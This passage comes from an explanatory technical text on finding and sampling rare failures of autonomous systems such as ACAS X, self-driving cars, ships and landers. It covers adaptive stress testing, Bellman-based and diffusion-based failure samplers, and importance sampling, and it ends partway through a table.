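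The simple disturbance model in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) illustrates the ranking. At each step, a pedestrian near a crossing accelerates in one of four directions, with probability 0.01 for each, or continues as before, with probability 0.96. Suppose two runs of the same length end in collisions, one with three accelerations and the other with five. Each extra acceleration replaces a factor of 0.96 with 0.01, so the second collision is 96², or about 9,200, times less likely, and its summed log-probability is 9.1 lower.

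The penalty has to be large enough, or the tester will learn to do nothing. The two-aircraft example shows this when treated as a single-step run in which both disturbances occur together. Let R be zero, and let the penalty for a safe run be either the margin or ten times the margin.

| Disturbance (x₁, x₂) | Outcome | log p(x) | Total with plain margin | Total with ten times the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
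| (0, 0) | Safe | −1.8 | −4.8 | −31.8 |
| (2.9, 2.9) | Safe | −10.2 | −10.3 | −11.2 |
| (3, 3) | Failure | −10.8 | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| (4, 5) | Failure | −22.3 | −22.3 | −22.3 |

With the plain margin, the best total is at (0, 0), an ordinary encounter, because causing a failure lowers the log-probability by more than it reduces the penalty. With ten times the margin, the best total is at (3, 3), one of the two most likely failures. Lee and colleagues give the general condition that the gap between R and the penalty must be large enough for the tester to first find a failure and then look for a more likely one. The gap needed depends on how unlikely the failures are, which nobody knows at the start.

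The method doesn't distinguish a grazing collision from a head-on one, because once a run fails, it only searches for more likely failures. Engineers who care about severity have to include it in the definition of failure.

### Steering with random seeds

In theory, any reinforcement learning algorithm can earn this reward. But the collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues had to test was a compiled program that hid its internal state, so no algorithm could observe that state or restart from the middle of an encounter. Their solution was to have the tester choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. A seed is the starting number from which the simulator generates a "random" disturbance, and the same seed always gives the same disturbance in the same state. To return to an earlier moment in a run, the tester resets the simulator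 and replays the seeds that led there.

Monte Carlo tree search decides which seeds to try. Each node of its tree stands for a sequence of seeds, and the search keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that follows each seed it has tried at that node. One iteration is one simulated run:

1. At each node, starting from the root, the search checks whether it has tried enough different seeds. If it has tried fewer than kN^α, where N is the number of visits to the node, it draws a new one at random.
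2. Otherwise it takes the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where n is how often it has tried that seed. The second term is large for neglected seeds, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first one that looked good.
3. On reaching a sequence that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node and finishes the run with random seeds, which amounts to ordinary simulation under the disturbance model.
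4. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for every seed it used inside the tree.

The search also stores the best run so far, because it often comes from the random part and would otherwise be lost. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which gives a node about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 180 after 1,000. Each seed therefore gets several visits to improve its estimate.

However, seeds 4,000 and 4,001 produce unrelated disturbances, so the tester can't make a promising gust slightly stronger and can only draw again. Every draw comes from the disturbance model, so an extreme disturbance at any one step is as rare as in plain Monte Carlo. In the one-step version of the two-aircraft example, this search would be no better than counting failures.

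The benefit comes from runs with many steps. Suppose x₁ arrived first and x₂ a few seconds later. A search that kept a promising x₁ would need, at best, about 370 draws to get the first disturbance past its limit and about 740 for the second, compared with 270,000 to get both at once. This depends on the miss distance showing that a large x₁ is promising before x₂ arrives. The margin in the example is a poor guide to this because it depends on the smaller of the two disturbances.

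### Stress-testing ACAS X

The aircraft system was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the collision avoidance system TCAS. Both systems monitor nearby traffic and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The logic of ACAS X came from numerical optimisation rather than a neural network, but the tester treated the system as a black box, so the same procedure would work on a network.

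Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations for two aircraft, all likely to lead to a near-collision, from a statistical model fitted to radar data from US airspace. Both aircraft carried the prototype. The disturbances were the pilots' own choices of speed, climb and turn, drawn from the same model. The sensors had no noise. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, taking five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to later ones. A run lasted up to 50 one-second steps and failed if the aircraft broke the separation rule above. Lee and colleagues did 2,000 runs from each starting situation.

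The search found a failure in 18 of the 100 situations. This 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting situations were already dangerous and the tester was steering the pilots. In each of the other 82 situations, either no failure was possible from that start or the search missed it.

In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. In one, the system issued a climb instruction to the first aircraft, but by the time its pilot responded, it was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. The system then reversed the instruction, but the next response delay made the reversal too late, and the run failed at 36 seconds. In other failures, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the instruction before obeying it, or two aircraft were about to pass safely when one suddenly climbed or dived at the other. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden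 manoeuvres even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots get an early traffic warning that the simulator left out.

With three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found failures in 25 of 100 starting situations, using 1,000 runs for each. One group of failures came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, then got the same instruction and stayed at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it. The search rediscovered it without any knowledge of the coordination logic, which is good evidence that it can find real design faults and not only failures caused by reckless pilots.

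The baseline was plain Monte Carlo, run for the same computing time on the same laptop, again with 100 two-aircraft situations. Tree search found more failures as the time increased, while plain Monte Carlo found none at any of the time limits. Tree search therefore beat random sampling at finding failures, but the experiment didn't compare it with the other optimisers.

The same team also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't. Two simulators run side by side on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and the tester is rewarded for making ACAS X fail while keeping TCAS safe. The search kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting situations. ACAS X failed in 28 of these 27,000 runs, which came from 10 starting situations. With the roles exchanged, TCAS failed in 39 runs from 22 starting situations.

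A separate count over about six million simulated encounters also favored ACAS X, with a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS. The counts of 28 and 39 are weak evidence on their own, because they depend on how much searching was done and many of those runs share a starting point. The individual runs are more useful. Several show that ACAS X warns later than TCAS to avoid needless alerts, and that the delay is harmful when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A designer can weigh this trade-off, which a single failure rate would not reveal.

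These tests date from the development of ACAS X. RTCA, the US body that sets aviation standards, accepted the system as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

### Deep learning and a car at a crossing

A neural network can replace the search tree. It receives the state and outputs a disturbance, or a distribution from which to draw one. Training gradually adjusts the network towards higher rewards. Unlike a search over seeds, it can slightly strengthen a promising gust. It can also apply what it learned in one part of a run to similar states elsewhere.

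*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) introduced this version on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk while one or more pedestrians try to cross. It reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the baseline, tree search, and found them more efficiently. In the follow-up, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the tester sets six numbers for each pedestrian at every step, covering the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the position and velocity that the car measures. The tester can therefore make a pedestrian step out, make the car misjudge where the pedestrian is, or combine a little of each.

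The 2019 comparison is more about search algorithms than the safety of any real car. Its stated next steps were to model sensors and pedestrians more realistically and to define failure more strictly. The definition matters at a crossing because counting every collision as a failure would include cases where a pedestrian walks into the side of a stationary car.

The follow-up also replaced the log-probability in the reward with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its average, allowing for correlations. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-probability falls with the square of this distance, so a reward based on the distance itself can rank failures differently. For example, a single disturbance of 4 standard deviations gets a higher reward than two of 2.5 each, because its total distance is smaller (4 against 5). But the pair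 is more likely, because its sum of squared distances is smaller (12.5 against 16).

Deep reinforcement learning usually needs to observe the simulator's state. Corso and colleagues describe avoiding this with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the run so far. Its inputs are the starting conditions and its own previous disturbances, so it can work with a simulator whose other details are hidden, and one trained network can handle many starting conditions.

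Choosing a miss distance is also difficult. Without one, every safe run earns a similar penalty and the tester has nothing to guide its search, while a badly chosen one may steer it towards harmless near misses. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) removes the need for such hand-made hints by adapting Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for problems where rewards are rare and come late. Go-Explore first builds a tree by exploring from points it has already reached, then uses deep reinforcement learning to turn what it found into a more dependable policy. The original algorithm stored simulator states in its tree, but the stress-testing version stores the history of disturbances, so it also works when the state is hidden.

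Training a tester takes a lot of computation, and developers keep changing the system under test. Corso and Kochenderfer studied how to reuse testers across ten versions of a car whose blind spot narrowed from 30 to 6 degrees. Continuing to train the last version's tester on the new version often produced a worse tester than starting from scratch. They had more success with a network that learns a new solution while also learning how much weight to give each old solution in each state.

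### Collisions at sea

An experiment with ships shows how much a tester can depend on one version of a system. Sitorus and colleagues simulated a ship with automatic collision avoidance and let the tester steer two other ships. The tester could give each ship up to five new waypoints but couldn't set its rudder directly. Each waypoint had to be within 30 degrees of the ship's current course, which kept the ship moving broadly towards its destination. An earlier version of the method, with a single adversarial ship, had produced only near-collisions.

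The collision avoidance system had a known weakness. It responded only to the ship it currently rated most dangerous, by halving the throttle and turning to starboard. Sitorus and colleagues trained testers with three reinforcement learning algorithms on 100 traffic situations, five times each, and counted the situations in which the tester caused a collision.

| Learning algorithm | Mean share of situations with a collision | Range over five training runs | Mean training time |
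|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO (has a memory) | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO (no memory) | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

The paper recommends the version of PPO with a memory because the simulator reveals only part of its state. That version beat ordinary PPO by 1.6 percentage points, which is well within the variation between training runs, and ordinary PPO had the best single run. The memory may have made training more consistent, but five runs are too few to be sure. The version with a memory clearly outperformed soft actor-critic, but soft actor-critic succeeded in one situation where both others failed, because it made a much sharper turn to catch a faster ship.

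Then they changed the system under test slightly, so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The best-studied tester had caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations, but against the changed system it caused collisions in only 19. After another ten million training steps, with each version of the system used half the time, it caused collisions in 55, so most of the apparent improvement had come from the tester being out of date. An engineer who reused the old tester without retraining it might well conclude that turning to port is safer.

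The experiment provides less evidence of how the ship would fare in real traffic. The reward penalises abrupt changes of course, using a normal distribution centred on no change, so the paths to collision look smooth. It also gives the tester a higher reward for steering towards an interception. But it contains no disturbance model fitted to how ships behave, and nobody has calculated how likely the collisions are. The study also has no random baseline, so it's unclear how many of the 100 situations would have ended in a collision with waypoints chosen at random. The tester was trained and evaluated on the same 100 situations, so its performance on new ones is unknown.

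### The most likely failure can still be rare

The density of the most likely failure doesn't measure how often a policy fails, even when the disturbance model is good and the search finds the true optimum. Policy B's most likely failure has about 90 times the density of policy A's, but B fails far less often because its failure region is tiny. Adaptive stress testing doesn't measure the size of that region.

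The density also depends on how many disturbances the simulator includes. Adding 98 sensor errors to the two-aircraft example, all standard normal and with no effect on the outcome, leaves the failure rate at 3.6 in a million but lowers the density of the most likely failure by a factor of about 10³⁹. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which one aircraft climbed into the other, and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the three-aircraft coordination fault. They treat these densities as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Engineers can use them to rank failures from the same starting situation and simulator, but they aren't the odds of an accident and can't be used to compare a two-aircraft encounter with a three-aircraft one.

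With many disturbances, the most likely failure may not resemble the failures that actually happen. In the enlarged example, all 98 irrelevant errors are exactly zero in the most likely failure, because zero is the most likely value for each. In an actual failure, about 31 of them would be more than one standard deviation from zero. An engineer who replays the most likely failure therefore sees a flight with no disturbances except the two that matter. This makes the cause easy to spot, but a repair that works in that flight still has to be tested under noisy conditions.

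## How can all the ways of failing be sampled, not just one?

A few hundred samples from the failure distribution would show what a policy's failures typically look like, including the ordinary noise, and how common each kind is. If 70% of the samples involve a late warning, then about 70% of failures in service will too, provided the disturbance model is right. Engineers can use these proportions to decide what to repair first, then replay the same samples on the repaired policy. If 80% of them now end safely, the repair has removed about 80% of the old failure probability, although it may have created new failures under other disturbances. The samples also help estimate the failure rate, because the failure distribution is the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

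An optimiser returns only one failure per search. In the two-aircraft example, that is either the climb or the descent, depending on where the search started, and repairing only that mode leaves half the failure probability in place. Restarting the search would soon find the other, because the two are equally likely. But suppose the policy coped slightly better with descents and failed on them only when x₁ was −3.2 or lower. Descents would still cause a third of all failures, yet an optimiser that always found the most likely failure would return the climb every time.

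Ten independent samples from the failure distribution would miss one of two equally likely modes about once in 500 tries. For a mode with 1% of the failure probability, 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Drawing these samples is hard because plain Monte Carlo would need about 80 million encounters to collect 300 failures.

### Working backwards from failure

One solution is to calculate how likely the system is to fail from each state it can be in. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, write this probability as v(s). They assume that the next state, s′, depends only on the present state s and the disturbance x, so that earlier history doesn't matter. Then

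- v(s) = 1 if s is a failure
- v(s) = 0 if the run has ended safely in s
- v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′) in every other state, summing over all possible disturbances

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states one step later. The calculation starts at the failures, where v is known, and works backwards to the states that lead to them, so it doesn't rely on finding rare failures by chance.

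With v in hand, the tester changes the probability of each disturbance according to how much it raises or lowers the danger:

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

A disturbance that doubles the probability of failure comes up twice as often as it naturally would, and one that makes failure impossible never comes up. The new probabilities still sum to one because the Bellman equation makes the numerators sum to v(s).

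Runs that follow this rule have exactly the failure distribution. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and every v between the first state, s₀, and the last, s_N, appears once above the line and once below, so it cancels:

Π p(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) v(sₜ) / v(sₜ₋₁) = p(x) × v(s_N) / v(s₀)

If a run ends safely, v(s_N) is zero, so such runs never occur. If it fails, v(s_N) is one, which leaves p(x) / v(s₀). Since v(s₀) is the probability of failing from the start, which is the failure rate p, this equals p(x) / p, the density of the failure distribution.

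The two-aircraft example illustrates this if the manoeuvre, x₁, again comes a few seconds before the sensor error, x₂. At the start, v is 3.6 in a million. After a climb or descent beyond the limit, it is 0.00135, the probability that the sensor error will also exceed its limit. After any smaller manoeuvre, it is zero. The sampling therefore multiplies the probability of an extreme climb by 0.00135 / 0.0000036, or about 370, raising it from 0.00135 to one half. The probability of an extreme descent also rises to one half. The sensor error then always exceeds its limit, so every run fails and each failure mode is sampled in the correct proportion.

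### Splitting a traffic scene into pairs

If we knew v exactly, we would not need to estimate the failure rate by sampling, because it is v at the starting state. But the equation needs a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles in a simulation. Corso and colleagues simulated a car turning left onto a two-lane road where other cars have right of way. They used 15 values for each car's position and 15 for its speed, which gives 900 states per car once the lane and indicator are included. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle, but five cars have about 590 trillion.

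Their answer was to split the five-car scene into four pairs, each consisting of the car under test and one other car. They solved each pair separately and combined the results:

v(s) ≈ w₀(s) v₀(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s)

Here v₁ to v₄ are the solutions for the four pairs, v₀ is a small neural network trained from scratch on the whole scene, and the weights w sum to one. A second network learns the weights, so a car about to cross the intersection can count for more than one far away. Because the result is a weighted average, the pairs alone cannot raise the estimated risk above that of the worst pair. If two cars each pose a 1% risk, the true risk may be nearly 2%, and v₀ has to supply the difference.

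In each 0.18-second step, another driver had a 97.6% chance of behaving normally. Otherwise the driver braked or accelerated unexpectedly, switched the indicator on or off, or changed their mind about turning. The comparison included the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the disturbances that come closest to causing failure.

| Method | Runs ending in a collision, two cars | Average log-likelihood | Runs ending in a collision, five cars | Average log-likelihood |
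|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Bellman equation | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The Bellman method found about 200 times as many collisions as plain Monte Carlo in the five-car scene, and they were far more plausible than those found by choosing disturbances uniformly. In one, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the car under test pulled out in front of it. An exact solution would have produced a collision in every run that started where one was possible. The method's rates of 17% and 22% fall short of that partly because the grid is coarse and the combination is approximate, so the samples only roughly follow the failure distribution. Corso and colleagues also let only one other driver misbehave at each step,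 which cut the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28 but ruled out collisions that need two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment.

Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), identifies the size of the state space as the main limit of the approach. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with learned distributions that also depend on the state. It uses several of them together because a single distribution may cover only one failure mode.

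### Treating failure as evidence

When a learned policy acts on an estimate built from everything it has observed, the vehicle's current state alone doesn't determine what happens next. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) avoids this problem by working with whole runs. It treats validation as Bayesian inference, starting with the disturbance model as the probability distribution and updating it on the evidence that the run failed. The result is the failure distribution.

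Markov chain Monte Carlo is the standard tool for sampling from such a distribution. It proposes a change to the current sequence of disturbances and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new sequence's density to the old one's. The unknown failure rate is in the denominator of both densities, so it cancels and isn't needed. But random changes to a sequence of several hundred numbers almost always lower its density, so the chain rejects most of them and hardly moves.

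Delecki and colleagues used a version called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the sequence of disturbances as a ball rolling over a landscape where likely failures lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses the slope to follow its path, and then accepts or rejects the place where it ends up. To get the slope, software differentiates the entire simulation, including the policy network, with respect to every disturbance, so this is not a black-box method.

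The landscape also needs a slope where the system is safe. In the true failure distribution every safe run has density zero, so the ground there gives no hint of which way to go. Delecki and colleagues replace the sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with a run's distance from failure, Δ, so that up to a constant the log-density becomes

log p(x) − Δ² / (2ε)

A failing run has Δ = 0 and receives no penalty, so failures keep their correct likelihoods relative to one another. The constant ε sets how soft the boundary is, and Delecki and colleagues found that values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well. A larger ε softens the boundary and admits more near misses, which are more common than failures. In the two-aircraft example, with the safety margin as the distance, about 40% of samples would be failures at ε = 0.01 but only 4% at ε = 0.1. Engineers can run the samples and discard those that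 don't fail.

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that balances a pendulum, the pedestrian crossing from the stress-testing work, and a lunar lander with noisy instruments. They compared it with plain Monte Carlo and with particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that doesn't use slopes.

| Share of samples that fail | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs | Plain Monte Carlo |
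|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

Computing slopes is slow, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still found failures faster than plain Monte Carlo did on the pendulum. These shares and the running times work out at about 445 failures per minute, against 15, though the paper gives a smaller advantage of 5 to 10 times. At the crossing, the other two methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found some in which the pedestrian changed course. In the lander's most likely failures, the altimeter first read slightly low and then, at the critical moment, too high, so the lander didn't brake hard enough.

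Sampling several modes is still difficult, because a chain that starts among the climbs in the two-aircraft example will probably never cross the safe region to the descents. Delecki and colleagues ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. This finds more modes, but the share of samples in each depends on how many chains started near it. If descents caused a third of the failures but half the chains started near them, half the samples would be descents.

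The pendulum results suggest that this happened. The network let the pendulum fall more easily to one side, and failures on that side had an average log-density of −17.4, compared with −28.1 on the other. Plain Monte Carlo samples failures in the right proportions, and its failures averaged −18.4, so nearly all of them must have been on the easier side. The chains' failures averaged −24.7, which implies that about two thirds were on the harder side. An engineer using the chains would learn that both kinds of failure exist, but could badly misjudge which is more likely.

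### Training a generator on near misses

Compiled software like the ACAS X prototype provides no slopes. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, need only a simulator that returns a safety margin. Their sampler is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. In training, a computer mixes random noise into each example in small steps until nothing else is left:

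xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ z

Here k is the step number, βₖ is the amount of noise added at that step, and z is a fresh standard normal variable for each number in x. The network learns to undo these steps. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The examples here are sequences of disturbances. The network is also given the safety margin each sequence produced, so engineers can later use it to generate sequences with a chosen margin.

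The obstacle is that there are no failures to train on at first. The algorithm gets to them in stages:

1. Draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run the system, and train the network on the results.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, usually half, have a margin below it.
3. Ask the network for disturbances with margins between zero and the threshold, and run the system on them.
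4. Add the results to the data, lower the threshold in the same way, and retrain on runs that came close enough to failure. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches zero.

Asking for a particular margin speeds this up considerably. In Delecki and colleagues' tests, the diffusion sampler needed about four rounds to get down to 3.6 in a million with the margins, and about eight without them. On the same problem, a method that faithfully kept the more dangerous half of the encounters each round would need 18.

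However, the algorithm uses the disturbance model only at the start. Later rounds train the network on its own output without correcting for how likely that output is. The algorithm doesn't guarantee that failures appear in the right proportions, so the proportions need to be checked.

### Density and coverage

Delecki and colleagues checked with two scores that compare generated runs with 1,000 true failures from plain Monte Carlo. Around each true failure they drew a ball just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other true failures. The scores are then

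coverage = share of the balls that contain at least one generated run

density = total number of generated runs found in the balls / (5 × number of generated runs)

A run that lies in several balls counts toward the density once for each ball. Low coverage means the sampler misses some kinds of failure, and low density means it generates failures unlike the common ones. A perfect sampler gets a density of about 1 and, with 1,000 generated runs, a coverage of about 0.97, because a few balls stay empty by chance. In the two-aircraft example, a sampler that drew climbs perfectly but never descents would also have a density of about 1, but its coverage would be about 0.5.

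One test reduced the two-aircraft problem to two normal variables with the same failure region. The others were a pendulum, a car crossing an intersection with errors in its perception of another car, a lunar lander landing on a pad, and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system. The comparison methods were adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy method whose distribution had two peaks. Each table cell gives density, coverage and the share of generated runs that failed.

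| Test | Numbers per disturbance sequence | Diffusion sampler | Cross-entropy method | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-aircraft problem | 2 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 90% | 0.64 / 0.26 / 18% | 0.50 / 0.11 / 87% |
| Pendulum | 100 | 0.87 / 0.90 / 80% | 0.45 / 0.47 / 60% | 0.58 / 0.12 / 34% |
| Intersection | 96 | 0.91 / 0.88 / 57% | 0.75 / 0.06 / 88% | 0.37 / 0.05 / 85% |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 0.65 / 0.88 / 67% | no failures found | 0.11 / 0.03 / 91% |
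| F-16 | 1,200 | 0.89 / 0.98 / 69% | 0.74 / 0.34 / 42% | 0.16 / 0.002 / 41% |

On the two-aircraft problem, the diffusion sampler was nearly perfect after 50,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would probably have found no failures in that many runs. The cross-entropy method covered only a quarter of the failures on average, even though it had a peak available for each mode. Its coverage of 0.47 on the pendulum is about what we would expect if it found only one of the two directions of fall. Adaptive stress testing made the lander miss its pad in 91% of runs, but nearly always in the same way. This is not a defect, because the method is designed to find the most likely failure, but its output would mislead anyone who treated it as a survey of failures.

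The lander's sampled failures fell into two groups, one for each side it drifted toward. In both groups, nearly constant errors in position and orientation caused the drift. This suggests correcting steady bias in the instruments before trying to reduce their random noise.

None of the systems tested used a learned policy, although that should matter little to a black-box method. A more serious limit is that computing the scores requires a set of true failures, and collecting one for the lander took two billion simulated landings, whereas the diffusion sampler used 100,000. Engineers can therefore measure coverage only on systems where they can collect true failures without the sampler, and have to hope that it carries over to other systems.

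### From one starting point to many, and to a commercial truck

The 2024 sampler works for one fixed starting situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the network the positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection so that it could generate sensor errors for any starting situation. They trained a separate network for each direction the other car might come from. They also ran about 770 million simulations over three weeks on a computer cluster to get true failures for comparison.

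| Other car comes from | Natural collision rate | Collision rate of generated runs | Increase | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 in a million | 21% | 147,000 times | 0.80 |
| West | 22 in a million | 0.9% | 430 times | 0.43 |
| East | 93 in a million | 1.6% | 170 times | 0.78 |
| North | 757 in a million | 0.5% | 6 times | 0.90 |

The results are much more uneven than in the earlier tests. The sampler did best in the case where collisions were rarest, where the cross-entropy method found none. In the north case, 90 hours of training made collisions only six times as common, so plain Monte Carlo may well take less computing time. In the west case, more than half of the true failures had no generated run nearby. Wang and colleagues chose the sensor noise to produce a workable number of collisions, so the natural rates in the table aren't those of a real car.

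*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied adaptive stress testing and the diffusion sampler to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise shifted the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and the diffusion sampler in 3% of 300. Computing cost about 2 cents per collision with stress testing and 52 cents with the diffusion sampler.

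The collisions that took less effort to find were less informative, because nearly all of them followed one pattern. Their average log-probability was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion sampler's. The size of the penalty for safe runs also mattered. When Warner and colleagues cut the fixed part of that penalty from 10,000 to 500 in a preliminary trial, the share of collisions fell from 96% to 45%, while the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,465.

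Four of the diffusion sampler's nine collisions were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the other five were failures of the planning software. Nine collisions are far too few to estimate how common each kind is. The sampler had only 1,000 training runs, compared with 50,000 or more in the 2024 tests, which may explain why so few of its samples failed.

Warner and colleagues also looked for common structure in 300 stress-testing failures using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. They sorted the failures into three groups and computed a typical noise pattern for each. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The patterns also showed that the tester added rightward errors before the leftward ones that actually caused the collision. An engineer studying a single failure could easily have mistaken the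 rightward errors for part of the cause.

Other recent methods find failures faster but no longer sample them in exact proportion to their likelihood. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, train a diffusion model on scenarios paired with the resulting behaviour, then multiply its density by exp(βS), where S is a learned score for closeness to failure. They prove that no other distribution with the same average score is closer to the original. But if S keeps rising as failures get worse, severe failures come up too often relative to mild ones. When tests on a real system are too expensive to repeat often, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a cheaper stand-in, such as a simulator or a related policy, to choose scenarios that are realistic but different from one another. On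 driving, manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

### A planner that looks ahead for failures

A car could also use a failure sampler while driving. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (July 2025), Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer built a planner for the same intersection that searches for possible collisions at every step. The original sampler uses 1,000 denoising steps and takes 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples. They trained a second network to imitate it in a single step, which cut the time to 0.28 seconds. The planner generates 200 sequences of sensor errors, simulates them, and keeps the 40 that come closest to a collision. It then computes the path that stays as far as possible from every position the other car occupies in those 40 runs.

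In 130,000 simulated crossings each, the planner had 11 collisions and the standard car-following controller it replaced had 29. If the two were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 such comparisons. But the planner failed to reach its destination within the 23 steps allowed in 85.6% of runs, and the standard controller failed in 86.7%, so the comparison is weak evidence about safety when cars cross at a normal pace.

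Making the sampler faster also reduced the variety of failures it generates. For cars coming from the north, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20, so the planner guards against only a narrow selection of failures there. The samples also describe how the old controller would fail, because Wang and colleagues trained the sampler on that controller and the planner uses the same controller to simulate possible futures. The new planner drives differently and may fail in ways that never appear among its 40 samples. To find those failures, engineers would have to train a new sampler with the planner as the system under test.

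## How can a failure rate be estimated from deliberately difficult tests?

Testers can estimate a failure rate from deliberately difficult encounters if they know how much more likely each one was in the test than in operation. A failure that the test made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction is the basis of importance sampling, which can estimate a failure rate of a few in a million from a few thousand runs.

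### Weighting each failure

Testers draw N disturbances from a proposal distribution, q(x), which they choose so that many runs fail. They run the system on each disturbance and calculate

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{m(xᵢ) ≤ 0}, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w(x) is the likelihood of disturbance x in operation, p(x), divided by its likelihood in the test, q(x). Safe runs add nothing to the sum. If q(x) equals p(x), every weight is one and the formula reduces to plain Monte Carlo.

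The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, because q(x) cancels from the expected contribution of a run:

∫ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × 1{m(x) ≤ 0} dx = ∫ p(x) 1{m(x) ≤ 0} dx = p

This holds for any proposal that can produce every possible failure. A poor proposal does its damage through the variance:

variance = (1/N) × [∫ (p(x)² / q(x)) 1{m(x) ≤ 0} dx − p²]

The integral is large if the proposal rarely produces a failure that is fairly common in operation. Such a failure has a large weight, so most estimates omit it and are too low, while the few that include it are far too high.

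The variance divided by p² is the square of the relative error. After N runs it equals D/N, where D depends only on the proposal. D is the chi-squared divergence between the failure distribution and the proposal, which measures how badly they match. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes this divergence as arising naturally from the theory. A relative error of 10% takes 100 × D runs. For plain Monte Carlo in the two-aircraft example, D is about 270,000, which gives the 27 million runs.

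If the proposal is the failure distribution itself, D is zero. Every run then fails and has weight p(x) / (p(x)/p) = p, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. This proposal can't be constructed exactly because it depends on the unknown p, but in practice an approximation is enough. *Optimality in importance sampling* points out that a proposal close to the best one does better than even ideal Monte Carlo sampling.

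### The two-aircraft example in 1,800 runs

The two most likely failures in the example are (3, 3) and (−3, 3), so a natural proposal is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at those points, each with a standard deviation of one in both directions. Each draw picks one of the centres with equal probability and adds an independent standard normal number to each coordinate. A run drawn around the climbing centre, (3, 3), fails if both coordinates are above 3. Each coordinate is above 3 half the time, so a quarter of these runs fail. The same fraction fails around the other centre, so the overall failure rate under the proposal is also a quarter.

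Near one centre, the other normal distribution contributes practically nothing to the density. For a failure, the weight is therefore

w(x) = p(x) / q(x) ≈ 2 exp(9 − 3(|x₁| + x₂))

| Disturbance (x₁, x₂) | Outcome | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
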